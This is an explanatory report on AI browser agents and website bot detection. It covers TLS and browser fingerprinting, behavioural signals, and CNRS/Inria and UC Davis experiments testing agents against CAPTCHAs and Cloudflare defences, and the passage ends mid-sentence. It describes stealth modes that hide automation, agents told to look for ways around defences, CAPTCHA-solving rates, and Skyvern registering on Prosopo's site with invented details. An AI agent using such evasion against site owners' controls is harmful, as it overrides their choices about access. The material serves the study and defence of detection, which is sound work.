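# AI browser agents and bot detection: how agents come to resemble human visitors, and which side is ahead

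## How websites tell programs from people, and what browser agents change

A browser agent is software in which a language model decides what to click, type and read in a real web browser, usually to do a task for someone, such as booking a flight, filling in a form or comparing prices. Bot detection, which predates browser agents, is how websites try to tell whether a visitor is a person or a program. "Bot" here means any program that visits websites automatically, with or without a language model. Industry estimates put bots at 30% to 50% of all web traffic.

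Site owners want some bot traffic, and few object to the bots that search engines send to index pages. Other bots try out stolen passwords, copy whole sites, or load pages so that advertisers pay for ads nobody saw. Bot detection was built to tell such programs from people, and it relied on most of them not using a browser the way a person does, or not using one at all. Browser agents use a browser, sometimes on the same computer and over the same connection as the person who sent them.

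### One visit, from connection to click

In *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), Cloudflare sorts the signals a website receives about a visitor into those the visitor must send to connect, those it volunteers, and those the server observes, such as the time of arrival. The company, whose network stands in front of more than a fifth of all websites, calls this information inherently imprecise because the site does not control the visitor's machine.

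A website can first check the visitor's internet address. It can look up which network the address belongs to, roughly where the visitor is, and whether reputation services have linked the address to abuse. Few people browse from a data centre, so a data-centre address suggests a program, while a home address suggests a person. But the address isn't conclusive, because hundreds of employees may share one company address and some bot operators route their traffic through home connections.

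Next the two sides set up encryption. The visitor's software opens with an unencrypted message that lists the encryption methods (ciphers), protocol versions and extensions it supports. The list and its order depend on the software, so a site can condense the message into a short code called a TLS fingerprint (JA4 is a common format) and compare it with the codes of known browsers. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that browsers have stable preferences and offer current protocol versions, while automated clients often offer outdated ones. The message can also reflect the visitor's hardware. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Kang, Jeong and colleagues recorded six agents and found that they fell into two groups by the order in which they listed their ciphers. The host machine was probably the cause, because Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, changes the order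 depending on whether the processor speeds up a particular cipher.

The visitor's software then requests the page and sends headers, which are short labelled lines. One header names the browser and its version, and another lists the languages the visitor prefers. A program can write anything in these lines, so they are mostly useful for spotting mismatches, either with each other or with the TLS fingerprint. A missing header can also reveal a program. Four of the six agents that Kang and colleagues tested left out the language header in nearly every request, whereas an ordinary browser would include it.

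Once the page loads, a script on it can read properties of the browser and device, such as screen size, fonts and processor count, which together make up the browser fingerprint. One property is meant to declare automation. MDN's *Navigator* page, part of the standard reference for web developers, defines it as the way for "co-operating" browsers to inform a page that a program is controlling them. Because browsers may not cooperate, a positive value shows that the browser is automated, but a negative value is only weak evidence that it isn't. The site may also present a challenge at this point, such as a CAPTCHA or a computation that takes the visitor's device some processing time.

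A web page can record what a visitor does. The browser creates an event for every key press, scroll and click, and marks each one as trusted or not. According to Google Chrome's *Event.isTrusted Sample*, an event is trusted if a user action produced it and untrusted if a script did. Checking this mark catches crude bots that fake clicks from inside the page, but not most browser agents. These agents act through an automation interface, which lets a program control the browser from outside, and the browser marks the resulting events as trusted, as Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*

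An agent has to wait for its language model, so Choudhary and colleagues expected its actions to come in quick bursts, less than a second apart, with longer gaps while the model works. Kang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ChatGPT. Gemini worked slowly and at even intervals, so the timing seems to depend on how each system is built.

Websites can use network evidence sooner than behavioural evidence. In tests by Kang and colleagues, encryption and header features did best over the first few requests, and behaviour caught up only as events accumulated. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) found in *FP-Agent* that a classifier using behaviour alone kept improving for about three minutes, by which time a typical agent had finished its task. A site that wants to block visitors on arrival therefore has to rely on network evidence, which is weakest against agents that run on a person's own machine.

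### The bots that came before

The simplest bots use tools such as cURL and wget to download the text of a page without opening a browser, so they run no scripts and produce no page events. Kang and colleagues sent three traditional crawlers through their test site in 30 sessions each, and none of the sessions left any trace of behaviour. A website can detect this kind of program just by checking whether the page's script ran.

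Many downloaders claim to be browsers anyway. To measure how many, Li, Amin Azad and colleagues, in *Good Bot, Bad Bot*, put up 100 websites in 2020 on domains that had never existed before. They didn't advertise the sites, so practically every visitor had to be a bot. Over seven months the sites received 26.4 million requests. Of 30,233 clients that presented themselves as Chrome or Firefox, 86.2% had the encryption and header patterns of something else, mostly ordinary programming libraries and command-line tools. The method has since become standard in this field. Researchers build a test site that records visits whose true source they know, so they don't have to rely on another detector to identify the bots.

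Scripted browsers are harder to spot. Frameworks such as Selenium, Puppeteer and Playwright let a programmer drive a real browser through a fixed list of steps. Because the browser is real, it runs the page's scripts and often opens its connections just as a person's browser does. Sites usually detected these bots by the automation property described above, or by a default window size that few people have. The bots also broke easily, because a script written for one page can't handle an unexpected challenge.

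Operators who wanted to stay hidden then began to falsify their fingerprints. For *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used an underground marketplace to buy traffic from 20 services that advertised realistic visits. The services sent 507,080 requests to the researchers' test site between September and November 2023. Of the two commercial detectors running on the site, DataDome caught 55.44% of the requests and BotD caught 47.07%. Blocklists of individual addresses would have helped little, since they covered under 16% of the requests.

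However, the bots' falsified fingerprints combined properties in ways that matched no device ever sold. Venugopalan and colleagues used these contradictions to derive rules that reduced the bot traffic evading DataDome by 48.11% and BotD by 44.95%. Changing one property to look more human tends to make it inconsistent with another, and the same problem occurs with agents.

### How a browser agent works

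An agent runs in a loop. The software around the model captures the current state of the browser, the model picks an action, the software carries it out, and the model receives the new state. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide for developers describes a version that uses screenshots. The model receives a screenshot and returns clicks, typing or scrolling, and a separate program executes these and sends back a new screenshot. Because the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, the agent can recover when a page changes or an error appears, which the scripted browsers could not do. OpenAI's *computer using agent* page presents this ability as a main feature of the design.

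Agents differ in what information the model receives. Some work from screenshots. Others read the page's structure (the DOM), which is the tree of elements from which the browser draws the page, or the accessibility tree, a condensed list of buttons, links and fields with their labels. Many systems mix these. An agent that relies on screenshots has to scroll to find a button further down the page, while one that reads the structure may detect it without scrolling, even if no human visitor could see it yet. Kang and colleagues built a page on which a button appeared only when the pointer rested on a certain panel. Of their six agents, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it, the two that the researchers had classed as working mainly from structure.

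Most agents act through the same automation interfaces as scripted browsers, either Playwright or the control channel built into Chrome. Mechanically, a browser agent is a scripted browser whose script is written by a model as it goes along. Choudhary and colleagues traced the signal that exposed their agents to the automation interface, and found no evidence of the model's reasoning in it. If that holds generally, a more capable model would not by itself make an agent harder to detect, but changing how the agent delivers its clicks might.

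The last design choice is where the browser runs. Cloud agents, such as ChatGPT Agent and Manus, use a browser on a company's servers. Local agents use the person's own computer and internet connection. Among these, Claude for Chrome is an extension in the user's existing browser, while Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas are whole browsers with an agent built in. Browser Use has both cloud and local versions.

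### What an agent inherits and what it has to produce

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) shows this difference most clearly, because it compares people and local agents using the same two laptops. Its dataset holds 1,383 visits from January and February 2026. No local agent came from a data-centre address or one with a record of abuse, because the agents used the researchers' own addresses. Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw, another local agent, produced TLS fingerprints that also appeared in human visits with Chrome. An extension can also inherit the user's cookies, so a site may treat it as a returning customer.

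Cloud agents run in their own environments, which are often unusual. In the same data, 88% of ChatGPT Agent's visits came from hosting infrastructure, and its TLS fingerprint matched no other tool's. It also reported 13 processor cores, which Wang and colleagues also recorded independently. Skyvern and the ordinary cloud version of Browser Use were less conspicuous at the network level. Each spread its visits over more than 30 networks, nearly all of them with clean addresses.

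Fayolle and colleagues then trained a classifier to identify the source of each visit as a person, a scripted browser or a particular agent. It was right 59.6% of the time with address data alone and 45.4% with TLS fingerprints alone. With both, its accuracy rose to 80.6%, and its remaining errors were among tools running on the local machines. Browser properties and headers alone gave 93.1%, and all the data combined gave 99.3%. So even the local agents had some detectable differences in the browser, at least on those two Linux laptops.

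Browser fingerprints performed less well in the test by Wang and colleagues, correctly labelling about 84% of visits by seven agents and 56 students. On the same Mac, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude produced identical fingerprints. The two teams collected different sets of properties, which may explain much of the gap in their results. The California study has a more serious limitation. The students used their own computers, and no agent ran on those machines, as a local agent normally would in real use. The researchers warn that people and agents could overlap in real use even though they did not in the study's data.

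An agent that runs on the user's own computer may not inherit all of the user's browser data and system settings either. Browser Use and Crawl4AI, an open-source crawling tool, start with an empty browser session unless the user arranges otherwise. Skyvern, running on a Mac set to Los Angeles time, reported a New York time zone and the wrong screen size.

Even when an agent uses an ordinary browser and a reputable IP address, its typing rhythm, scrolling, pointer movements and pauses between actions have to come from the model and its automation interface. Wang and colleagues found that the pointer jumped straight to its target in all seven agents they studied, whereas a person's pointer moves across the page. When an agent runs on a user's own machine, it is mainly behaviour that distinguishes it from a person.

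Much of the resemblance described so far is a by-product. Claude for Chrome looks like the user's Chrome because it runs in that browser and falsifies nothing, whereas the 2020 bots that identified themselves as Firefox were really a few lines of Python. Wang and colleagues conclude that existing agents "do not actively evade detection out of the box," which seems fair for the big commercial products but is too generous to the field as a whole. ChatGPT Agent even signs its requests so that sites can verify who operates it, using a proposed standard named Web Bot Auth. But Fayolle and colleagues found concealment features in every open-source agent they examined, and some makers advertise a stealth mode, a setting that is supposed to hide the signs of automation.

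These stealth modes often made agents easier to detect. Browser Use's stealth mode connected from data-centre addresses in 98% of visits, compared with 2% for its ordinary cloud mode. The researchers could not tell whether this was intended or a mistake in the setup. Crawl4AI's stealth mode altered browser properties, which created combinations that are rare among real visitors. The purchased traffic of 2023 had the same problem.

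### Distinguishable, detected, blocked

Claims that agents "beat" or "fail" bot detection tend to combine questions that need separate evidence. Researchers can show in a laboratory that an agent's visits differ measurably from a person's without showing that any product on the market uses that difference. A site owner may also let in a visitor they know is automated.

Commercial products include the last of these steps. According to Cloudflare's *Bot Management for Enterprise* documentation, the company's fixed rules immediately give an automated request a score of 1, and the customer chooses whether to block it or issue one of several challenges. Cloudflare now argues that websites shouldn't test for whether a visitor is human, because "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." A site that sells train tickets, for example, has little reason to block an agent trying to buy one.

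In *FP-Agent*, Wang and colleagues built a classifier that recognised all seven agents they tested, but six of the seven still completed every task when the researchers switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which its bot directory lists by name, so the block probably relied on Manus identifying itself. The comparison favours the classifier, because the researchers had trained it on those same agents, while Cloudflare applied its general rules. They also observed only whether Cloudflare blocked a visit, so it is unclear what its paid products might have recognised.

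Fayolle and colleagues similarly found that every tool could be identified, but that several were never blocked. Another free Cloudflare feature even let through cURL, which is not an AI agent and can be identified from a single request header, where it states its own name. The researchers attribute this to the good reputation of their university's IP addresses.

### How to read a detection score

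In a hypothetical set of 1,000 visits to a site, agents make 100 and people make 900. A detector flags 120 visits as automated, of which 90 are by agents and 30 are by people. Its recall, the share of agent visits it catches, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 90 out of 120, or 75%. The F1 score, which combines the two as twice their product divided by their sum, is 0.82. The false positive rate, the share of human visits wrongly flagged, is 30 out of 900, or 3.3%.

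That last figure is close to the actual result in *FP-Inconsistent*, whose rules correctly passed 96.84% of traffic from real users and flagged the other 3.16%, or about 316 in every 10,000 requests. DataDome advertises a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000. For a shop that loses a sale each time it turns away a customer, the false positive rate may well matter more than recall.

Recall alone doesn't show that a detector works, because a detector can catch every agent by flagging every visitor. Choudhary and colleagues found an example while searching for the smallest set of measurements that could detect agents. A detector using only one measurement caught 100% of agents, but its precision was 0.33 because it had labelled every visit an agent and agents made up a third of the test data.

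Precision depends on what share of visitors are agents. If only 10 of the 1,000 visitors in the example were agents, the same detector would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag 33 people, and its precision would fall from 75% to 21%. Most of the experiments on browser agents use test data in which agents are as common as people or far more common, so their precision figures would not apply to a site where agents are rare.

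Nearly all the high scores also come from closed-world tests, in which every visitor belongs to a class the detector was trained on. The classifier in *FP-Agent* was trained on seven agents and humans, so it has to label an eighth agent as one of those seven or as human. Choudhary and colleagues trained several detectors on only human visits and simulated bots, then tested them on real agents. A neural network classified 39.1% of the agents as human, a random forest 30.0%, and XGBoost none. The researchers consider XGBoost's result brittle because the model relied on incidental gaps in the data, such as missing scroll events.

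## Six agents against nine protected websites: the CNRS and Inria test

Fayolle and colleagues at the French public research bodies CNRS and Inria tested which common defences keep browser agents out and whether a site can identify the ones that get in. Two of their six agents got past every defence, but a classifier could still identify the tool behind almost every visit.

### The sites and their visitors

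The researchers built ten nearly identical websites, each with a short article and a form for publishing a post. A visitor had to load the page, publish a post under an invented name and report an identifier displayed on the page. One site was open to everyone, seven had one kind of defence each, and the last two combined four kinds.

Twelve tools visited these sites: three downloaders (cURL, wget and Scrapy), three frameworks for scripted browsers (Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer), and six agents (OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern). Crawl4AI is a borderline agent because it mainly extracts content and can't handle tasks such as purchases. Several agents ran with more than one model or in a stealth mode, which made 16 agent configurations. The researchers left out ordinary chatbots such as Gemini because they usually fetch a page with a plain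 request, much as cURL does, and a site can easily block them.

Between 28 January and 24 February 2026, the researchers recorded 1,449 visits, including 1,079 by agents and 40 of their own. They kept 1,383, excluding 61 that Cloudflare stopped before they reached the researchers' servers, three on which OpenClaw timed out, and two that didn't match any network recording. The identification results therefore leave out some of the visits that were easiest to catch.

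Each agent had about 15 seconds per step and one retry. When an agent failed, the researchers tried again with instructions that allowed it to look for a way around the defence, but this didn't improve the overall success rate.

### Who got in

| Defence on the site | Agent configurations admitted (of 16) | Scripted browsers admitted (of 3) | Downloaders admitted (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt file | 16 | 3 | 2 |
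| Filter on the stated browser name | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| Anubis (computation) | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Turnstile (Cloudflare) | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloudflare's free bot controls | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 (Google) | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Prosopo CAPTCHA | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| robots.txt, name filter, Prosopo and Anubis | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| robots.txt, name filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's free controls | 10 | 0 | 0 |

OpenClaw, a local agent, entered all nine protected sites with both of the models it ran on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Claude for Chrome, also local, entered all nine with Sonnet 4.5 and seven with Opus 4.5. ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern, which run in the cloud, entered seven and six sites respectively. The scripted browsers each entered five, cURL and wget three, and Scrapy one.

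The table counts a tool as admitted even if it needed the looser instructions, and it doesn't show how often a tool succeeded. That matters most for Claude for Chrome, as the results with the Prosopo CAPTCHA show.

### What each defence tests

A robots.txt file publicly lists the pages a site's owner doesn't want bots to visit, but nothing enforces it. Scrapy stayed out because it obeys the file by default. The other two downloaders never requested the file. The name filter blocks visitors whose request header names a known bot. It had no effect on the agents, which run in real browsers and usually name a browser in that header. The researchers conclude that both measures depend on the goodwill of whoever runs the bot.

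Anubis makes the visitor's browser solve a small computational problem before the page loads. One person hardly notices the delay, but someone loading millions of pages has to pay for the processor time. The downloaders failed because they can't run the script that does the computation. Their request headers also contained their names, which Anubis checks first. Every scripted browser and agent passed, since any real browser does the computation automatically. Anubis doesn't test whether a person is present, but it can make automated visits more expensive, and the researchers think running costs still limit who can use agents on a large scale.

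Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores each visit instead of showing a puzzle, and the site owner sets the passing score. The scripted browsers passed because their configurations were close enough to those of genuine browsers. This is a weak result for Google's product, because all three frameworks also set the automation property, which identifies a browser as automated.

Cloudflare's Turnstile also checks the browser in the background, but presents a challenge if something looks wrong. It flagged the scripted browsers, whose scripts had no instructions for dealing with the challenge. Scripted bots have long had this weakness, which most of the agents didn't share.

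ChatGPT Agent was one of the two agent configurations that failed Turnstile. Cloudflare never denied it access, but the verification didn't finish, probably because of something in the agent's request headers. The agent then gave up or tried something else. Permission didn't carry over between sites, but the agent sometimes opened the neighbouring test sites and clicked buttons there as if it might.

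The Prosopo CAPTCHA stopped more agents than any other single defence. A visitor has to work out what the challenge requires and then operate the control correctly. Several agents managed only the first step. Browser Use and Claude for Chrome, when the latter ran on Opus 4.5, sometimes found the right element but failed to click it. Skyvern repeatedly reloaded the page, or went to Prosopo's website and tried to register with invented details. In these cases the CAPTCHA worked because the agents were bad at operating web pages, which developers have good reason to fix for ordinary tasks too.

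The researchers counted an agent's refusal to solve a CAPTCHA as a blocked visit. Claude for Chrome declined to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA in 20 attempts, citing safety guidelines against getting around human-verification checks, and OpenClaw declined once. In *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, an undated test by Roundtable, a company that sells bot detection, many agents also refused to attempt CAPTCHAs, and most solved them easily when they tried.

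How well a CAPTCHA stops agents thus depends partly on what the agents' makers allow. Fayolle and colleagues write that Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5 "reliably" got past everything, which is hard to reconcile with 20 refusals unless they all came from Opus 4.5. They also attribute the failure with Opus 4.5 to that model being less capable, although Anthropic released it after Sonnet 4.5 and as the stronger model. With so few details about individual attempts, the difference between the two models may not mean much.

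The last single defence combined two free Cloudflare features, one against bots in general and one against AI bots. It let all three downloaders through. After checking their logs, the researchers concluded that the general feature blocks only traffic from known data centres, whereas their local tools connected from university addresses. This explains why Browser Use's stealth mode, which connects from data centres, failed, but not why the ordinary version of Crawl4AI also failed, since that ran on one of the researchers' laptops.

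Combining defences stopped all the older tools but added little against agents. The four configurations that passed the bundle with Prosopo were the same four that passed Prosopo alone. The bundle with Turnstile did slightly better than its parts, stopping one cloud configuration of Browser Use that passed all four components separately. That may be an effect of the combination or just variation between attempts. The researchers add that stacking CAPTCHAs will also annoy human visitors.

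The test covered only the free tiers of Cloudflare's service, and both CAPTCHA products ran with their default settings. The results show roughly how much protection a small site gets without paying or changing the settings, but not how well a bank or an airline with a commercial contract would be protected.

Testing from university addresses was fairly realistic for local agents, because someone who uses Claude for Chrome at home will usually have a clean address too. A large downloading bot would more often run from a data centre, where even Cloudflare's free controls might have caught it, so the results for cURL and wget probably overstate how well they avoid detection.

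### Telling the tools apart

To test whether the source of a visit could be identified, the researchers used a Random Forest, a classifier that combines the answers of many decision trees. They left out the downloaders, which left 1,370 visits. They trained the classifier on 80% of these visits and tested it on the other 20%, then repeated this for a total of ten random splits and averaged the results.

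| Evidence available to the classifier | Accuracy | F1 | What it still confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 0.596 | 0.540 | Tools on the researchers' own machines |
| TLS fingerprint | 0.454 | 0.415 | Local tools, and the two cloud modes of Browser Use |
| Address and TLS fingerprint | 0.806 | 0.791 | Local tools |
| Browser properties and headers | 0.931 | 0.931 | The two cloud modes of Browser Use |
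| All of these | 0.993 | 0.993 | Almost nothing |

An IP address identifies the network a visit comes from, not the software making it. The researchers' own visits, the scripted browsers and the local agents all used the same connections, so the classifier couldn't separate them by address. More data wouldn't help, because a local agent would still share its user's address. Cloud agents are easier to recognise because each company chooses its own network arrangements. ChatGPT Agent always arrived through Cloudflare's network in the European Union. Browser Use and Skyvern advertise routing through home connections in the United States, which makes their addresses much less useful to a site that checks only for data centres.

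TLS fingerprints are similarly limited, because the encryption code belongs to the browser. Neither the language model nor stealth mode significantly changed the fingerprints. The researchers found only 21 distinct fingerprints in the whole dataset.

The same tool could also produce several fingerprints. A browser's opening message depends on the transport protocol and on whether the browser is resuming an earlier session, and it can change when the browser updates. The opening messages of two Firefox versions in the study differed by a single extension. So a site can't assume that one fingerprint means one kind of visitor.

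The classifier identified ChatGPT Agent perfectly from its TLS fingerprint alone. The agent's opening message offered 28 encryption methods, more than most of the other tools, and only 12 extensions, fewer than most. The researchers think OpenAI may have chosen this combination so that the agent can connect to older websites. A cloud agent starts from the same prepared environment each time, so its fingerprint values are stable, and few people have a computer set up that way. A local agent's values vary with its users' machines.

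Address and TLS evidence work well together because each can catch agents that the other misses. A cloud agent that spreads its visits over dozens of home networks may still have a distinctive TLS fingerprint. Browser Use's most common fingerprint, for example, appeared in no other tool's visits. With both kinds of evidence, the classifier identified every cloud agent.

The researchers also gave each property a score for how well it characterises a tool. For a value *v* and a tool *t*, the score is

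V(*v*, *t*) = P(*v* | *t*) × (1 − P(*v* | other tools)).

The first term is the share of the tool's visits that have the value, and the second is the share of all other visits that don't. A value scores close to 1 if the tool always has it and nothing else does. ChatGPT Agent's TLS fingerprint scored 1.00. Claude for Chrome's most common fingerprint appeared in 60% of its visits and about 12% of all other visits, so it scored 0.60 × 0.88, or 0.53.

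The fingerprint behind that second score is an ordinary Chrome one. It seemed fairly distinctive because the dataset contained few Chrome users. On a public website, where Chrome users may be the majority, it would be almost useless for finding Claude. Fayolle and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't mean a TLS fingerprint is enough to identify a tool.

Browser properties were the most useful for telling the local tools apart. For instance, a page can check whether the browser allows access to the camera or the user's location, blocks it, or would ask the user first. The pattern of results distinguished all the tools fairly well. Most of these queries failed in ChatGPT Agent's browser, while the results for Claude for Chrome were closer to those from the human visits. These differences come from how each tool starts and configures its browser, and they often stayed the same between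 visits.

### Why hiding often backfired

Six of the 16 agent configurations failed reCAPTCHA v3. Four of them were modes meant to conceal automation, and the other two were versions of Skyvern, whose makers advertise built-in avoidance of bot detection. The ordinary versions of Crawl4AI and Browser Use passed, and so did the three scripted browsers, which did not conceal their automation.

For Crawl4AI, the likely reason is a contradiction like those Venugopalan and colleagues found in purchased bot traffic. Its stealth mode put an old browser version in the request header, while the browser still reported its real version to scripts on the page. A site can detect this mismatch by comparing the two versions, without any information specific to Crawl4AI.

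Browser Use's stealth mode failed for a different reason. The classifier detected no notable difference between its browser properties and those of the ordinary cloud mode. The visible change was that stealth mode used data-centre IP addresses, many of which Google and Cloudflare already distrusted. It failed on five of the nine protected sites, while the ordinary cloud mode failed on two or three, depending on the model.

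The results for Crawl4AI are more mixed than the researchers' summary suggests. The ordinary version failed on four sites, while one of its two concealment modes failed on five and the other on three. Both modes got past Cloudflare's free controls, which had stopped the ordinary version. The finding that stealth modes make agents easier to detect therefore holds often, but not always. It comes from tests of two products over four weeks, and their developers can correct a contradiction once someone has published it.

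### How much the 99.3% means

The classifier's accuracy mostly measures how well it tells tools from each other. Only 40 of the 1,370 visits were human, so each test set had about eight human visits. Mistaking one of them for an agent would have lowered overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Half of the human visits used Firefox, which none of the six agents used. That leaves 20 human visits for the comparison that matters most to a website, between a person using Chrome and an agent using the same browser. Even if the classifier made no mistakes in 20 independent visits, its true error rate could be as high as 15%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). This sample is too small to estimate how many customers a shop would turn away.

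The visits weren't independent either, because the researchers made all 40 on the same two Linux laptops. The classifier may have learned things about those laptops that have nothing to do with automation. The most common screen size was 2560 × 1440 pixels in the human visits but 1920 × 1080 for Claude for Chrome, OpenClaw and the local version of Browser Use, possibly because someone had plugged in a larger monitor for the human visits. An agent running in another user's browser would report that user's screen size.

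It was also a closed-world test. The researchers came closest to an open test when they left their sites running from 8 January to 8 May 2026 and applied the same method to visitors they hadn't arranged, excluding the weeks of the main experiment. They found no clear match with any of the six agents. Most of the visitors were downloaders, crawlers for search engines and AI companies, and security scanners. This is weak evidence of how common agents are, because few people would send one to an unadvertised website about clocks.

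The finding that cloud agents stand out still holds, because their unusual fingerprints come from the companies' own infrastructure and wouldn't change with a different set of human visitors. For local agents, the study shows only that browser differences existed on two particular laptops. A site would need many more human visitors to know which of those differences were reliable. The study also didn't measure behavioural signals, which might have strengthened the case.

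Several tools changed noticeably during the four months of the study. The agents ran on models such as Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, all of which now have successors. A newer model shouldn't affect an agent's IP address or TLS fingerprint, but it could well affect how often the agent solves a CAPTCHA.

### CAPTCHA results since then

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs (Lausson, *« I'm Not a Robot »*, 2026). The levels include drawing a perfect circle and parking a car, according to *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The game takes far more skill than most CAPTCHAs, but it has no reason to check a visitor's address or browser, or to block someone who solves its puzzles like a machine.

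By contrast, a transcript that Anthropic published the same month shows a CAPTCHA obstructing an agent. In a security evaluation, Mythos 5, a model so capable that Anthropic restricted access to it, tried to register an account on a public website. Hundreds of the transcript's 1,022 pages were about the CAPTCHA it met there, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA*. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of the model going over the same images repeatedly, unable to decide which shape didn't match the others, until the challenge expired. A time limit long enough for a person may be too short for a model that deliberates over every image.

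These two incidents involved different models and different puzzles, and they don't establish a pass rate. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure pass rates, although for somewhat older models.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA in a simulated browser environment. On clean pages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved an average of 90.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 35.4%, and the weakest model, Qwen-Max, 9.4%. Scores varied widely between puzzles. Four of the five leading models transcribed distorted text perfectly, and the fifth, Grok 4, got nearly 98% right. When they had to click icons in a given order, the best of them solved 55.5%, and GPT-5.4 solved 25.3%.

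Scores were considerably lower on harder versions of five of the tasks, where Opus 4.6 averaged 62%, GPT-5.4 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%. Surrounding the CAPTCHA with irrelevant or misleading page content had a smaller and less consistent effect. It lowered Opus 4.6's score on the full set of tasks to 79.2% but did not change GPT-5.4's. Song and colleagues found that weaker models tended to misread the puzzle, mid-range models recognised the target but clicked or dragged imprecisely, and the strongest lost track of tasks with several steps. The mid-range models' failures resemble Browser Use's failure on the Prosopo CAPTCHA.

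*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 4,000 puzzles of 20 types. Two human annotators solved 94.1%, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. A small open model scored 11.4%, mainly because it seldom pressed the submit button. On the few puzzles that submitted automatically, it averaged 56.6%. Low scores like the 11.4% can rise quickly, since pressing a button is easy for a model to learn.

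The human figure may be too high for the general public. 爱范儿 also cites a 2023 comparison by Searles and colleagues in which people solved various CAPTCHAs 50% to 85% of the time, while published attacks on the same types succeeded 85% to 100% of the time. Those attacks used programs built to break CAPTCHAs, so a determined operator could get past many of them before browser agents worked well. Agents have spread this ability to more people, and someone who only wants to book a table may now have it without seeking it.

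A model that solves 70% of puzzles would succeed within two attempts 91% of the time if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.3²). They probably aren't, because a model that fails one icon puzzle is likely to fail the next. A site could exploit this by choosing the kinds of puzzle that models fail most often, but as models improved it would have to replace them with others that were still easy enough for people.

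Song and colleagues also checked how the models reached their answers. For eight of the ten tasks, they built versions that accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle as intended. On these tasks, Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8% and GPT-5.4 from 65.8% to 26.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 71.3% to 45.0%, which was still the best result of the eight models. The researchers wrote the rules themselves and didn't test them on people, so it's unclear how many human visitors would also have failed.

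## Typing, scrolling and mouse movement: the University of California, Davis test

The French researchers recorded how each visitor connected and which browser it used, but not how it typed, scrolled or moved the pointer. Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, measured all three for *FP-Agent*, published in May 2026. Their classifier could identify seven agents and a group of students from behaviour alone, almost without error, if it had been trained on the task they were doing, but it made many mistakes on an unfamiliar task.

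### The tasks and the measurements

Visitors to the researchers' test site had three tasks. One was to book a flight from San Francisco to New York, choosing a date and a seat and entering invented traveller and payment details. Another was to search a shop for keyboards, filter the results to those under $50, and put the first three in the cart. The third was to read a forum thread about which AI chatbot people prefer and reply with a summary of it. The researchers instructed the agents to type the reply, not paste it.

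Five local agents (Atlas, Browser Use, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Skyvern) and two cloud agents (ChatGPT Agent and Manus) each did about 1,000 trials. Fifty-six undergraduates completed 546 sessions for course credit, or about ten each.

The researchers reduced the page events of each session to 50 behavioural measurements: 24 of the pointer, 16 of typing and 10 of scrolling. Most are summaries, such as the median time a key stayed down or how much scroll length varied. One classifier used these measurements, another used the browser fingerprint, and a third used both. Each chose among eight labels, one for each agent and one for people. Mistaking one agent for another therefore counted as an error, even though the classifier had correctly ruled out a person.

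### Typing

Two durations describe the rhythm of typing. *TypeNet* (2020), a study of recognising people by how they type, defines hold latency as the time between pressing a key and releasing it, and inter-key latency as the time between releasing one key and pressing the next. The table below compares the students with two of the agents, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column is approximate because it is 1,000 divided by the sum of the two averages.

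| Visitor | Gap between keys (ms) | Time each key stays down (ms) | Keys per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 120 (79) | 97 (27) | 4.6 |
| Manus | 1.4 (0.2) | 53 (0.5) | 18 |
| Claude for Chrome, when told to type | 0.6 (0.2) | 0.9 (0.2) | 670 |

The students typed at an ordinary speed; *TypeNet* reports an average of 5.1 keys a second, with a standard deviation of 2.1. Manus held its keys down for about half as long as a person, which might not look odd on its own, but its timing hardly varied. For all four agents that typed key by key, the gaps between keystrokes had a standard deviation of less than a millisecond.

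These differences come from how an agent enters text. The language model produces a whole name or sentence at once, and the software around it then puts that text in the field. A program doesn't have to move fingers between keys as a person does, so it pauses only if its developers tell it to or the browser delays it. Three of the agents, including ChatGPT Agent, pasted their text instead of typing it. Claude normally set the field's value directly, so the page recorded a change to the field but no key presses. Claude was the only agent that switched to typing when instructed to in the forum task.

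The source code of the two open agents confirms this explanation. Skyvern enters all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once, then types the rest with a fixed pause between key presses. Browser Use's code also sets a fixed pause, of 18 milliseconds, but the test site recorded gaps of only about 5 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues think the browser held back key presses while it redrew the page, then processed several in a burst. A website therefore measures the combined effect of the agent's software and the browser, so the same agent might show a different rhythm on a slower page.

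To express how far two groups differ, the researchers used an effect size, *r*, that runs from −1 to 1. If *p* is the probability that a randomly chosen human value is higher than a randomly chosen agent value, then, ignoring ties,

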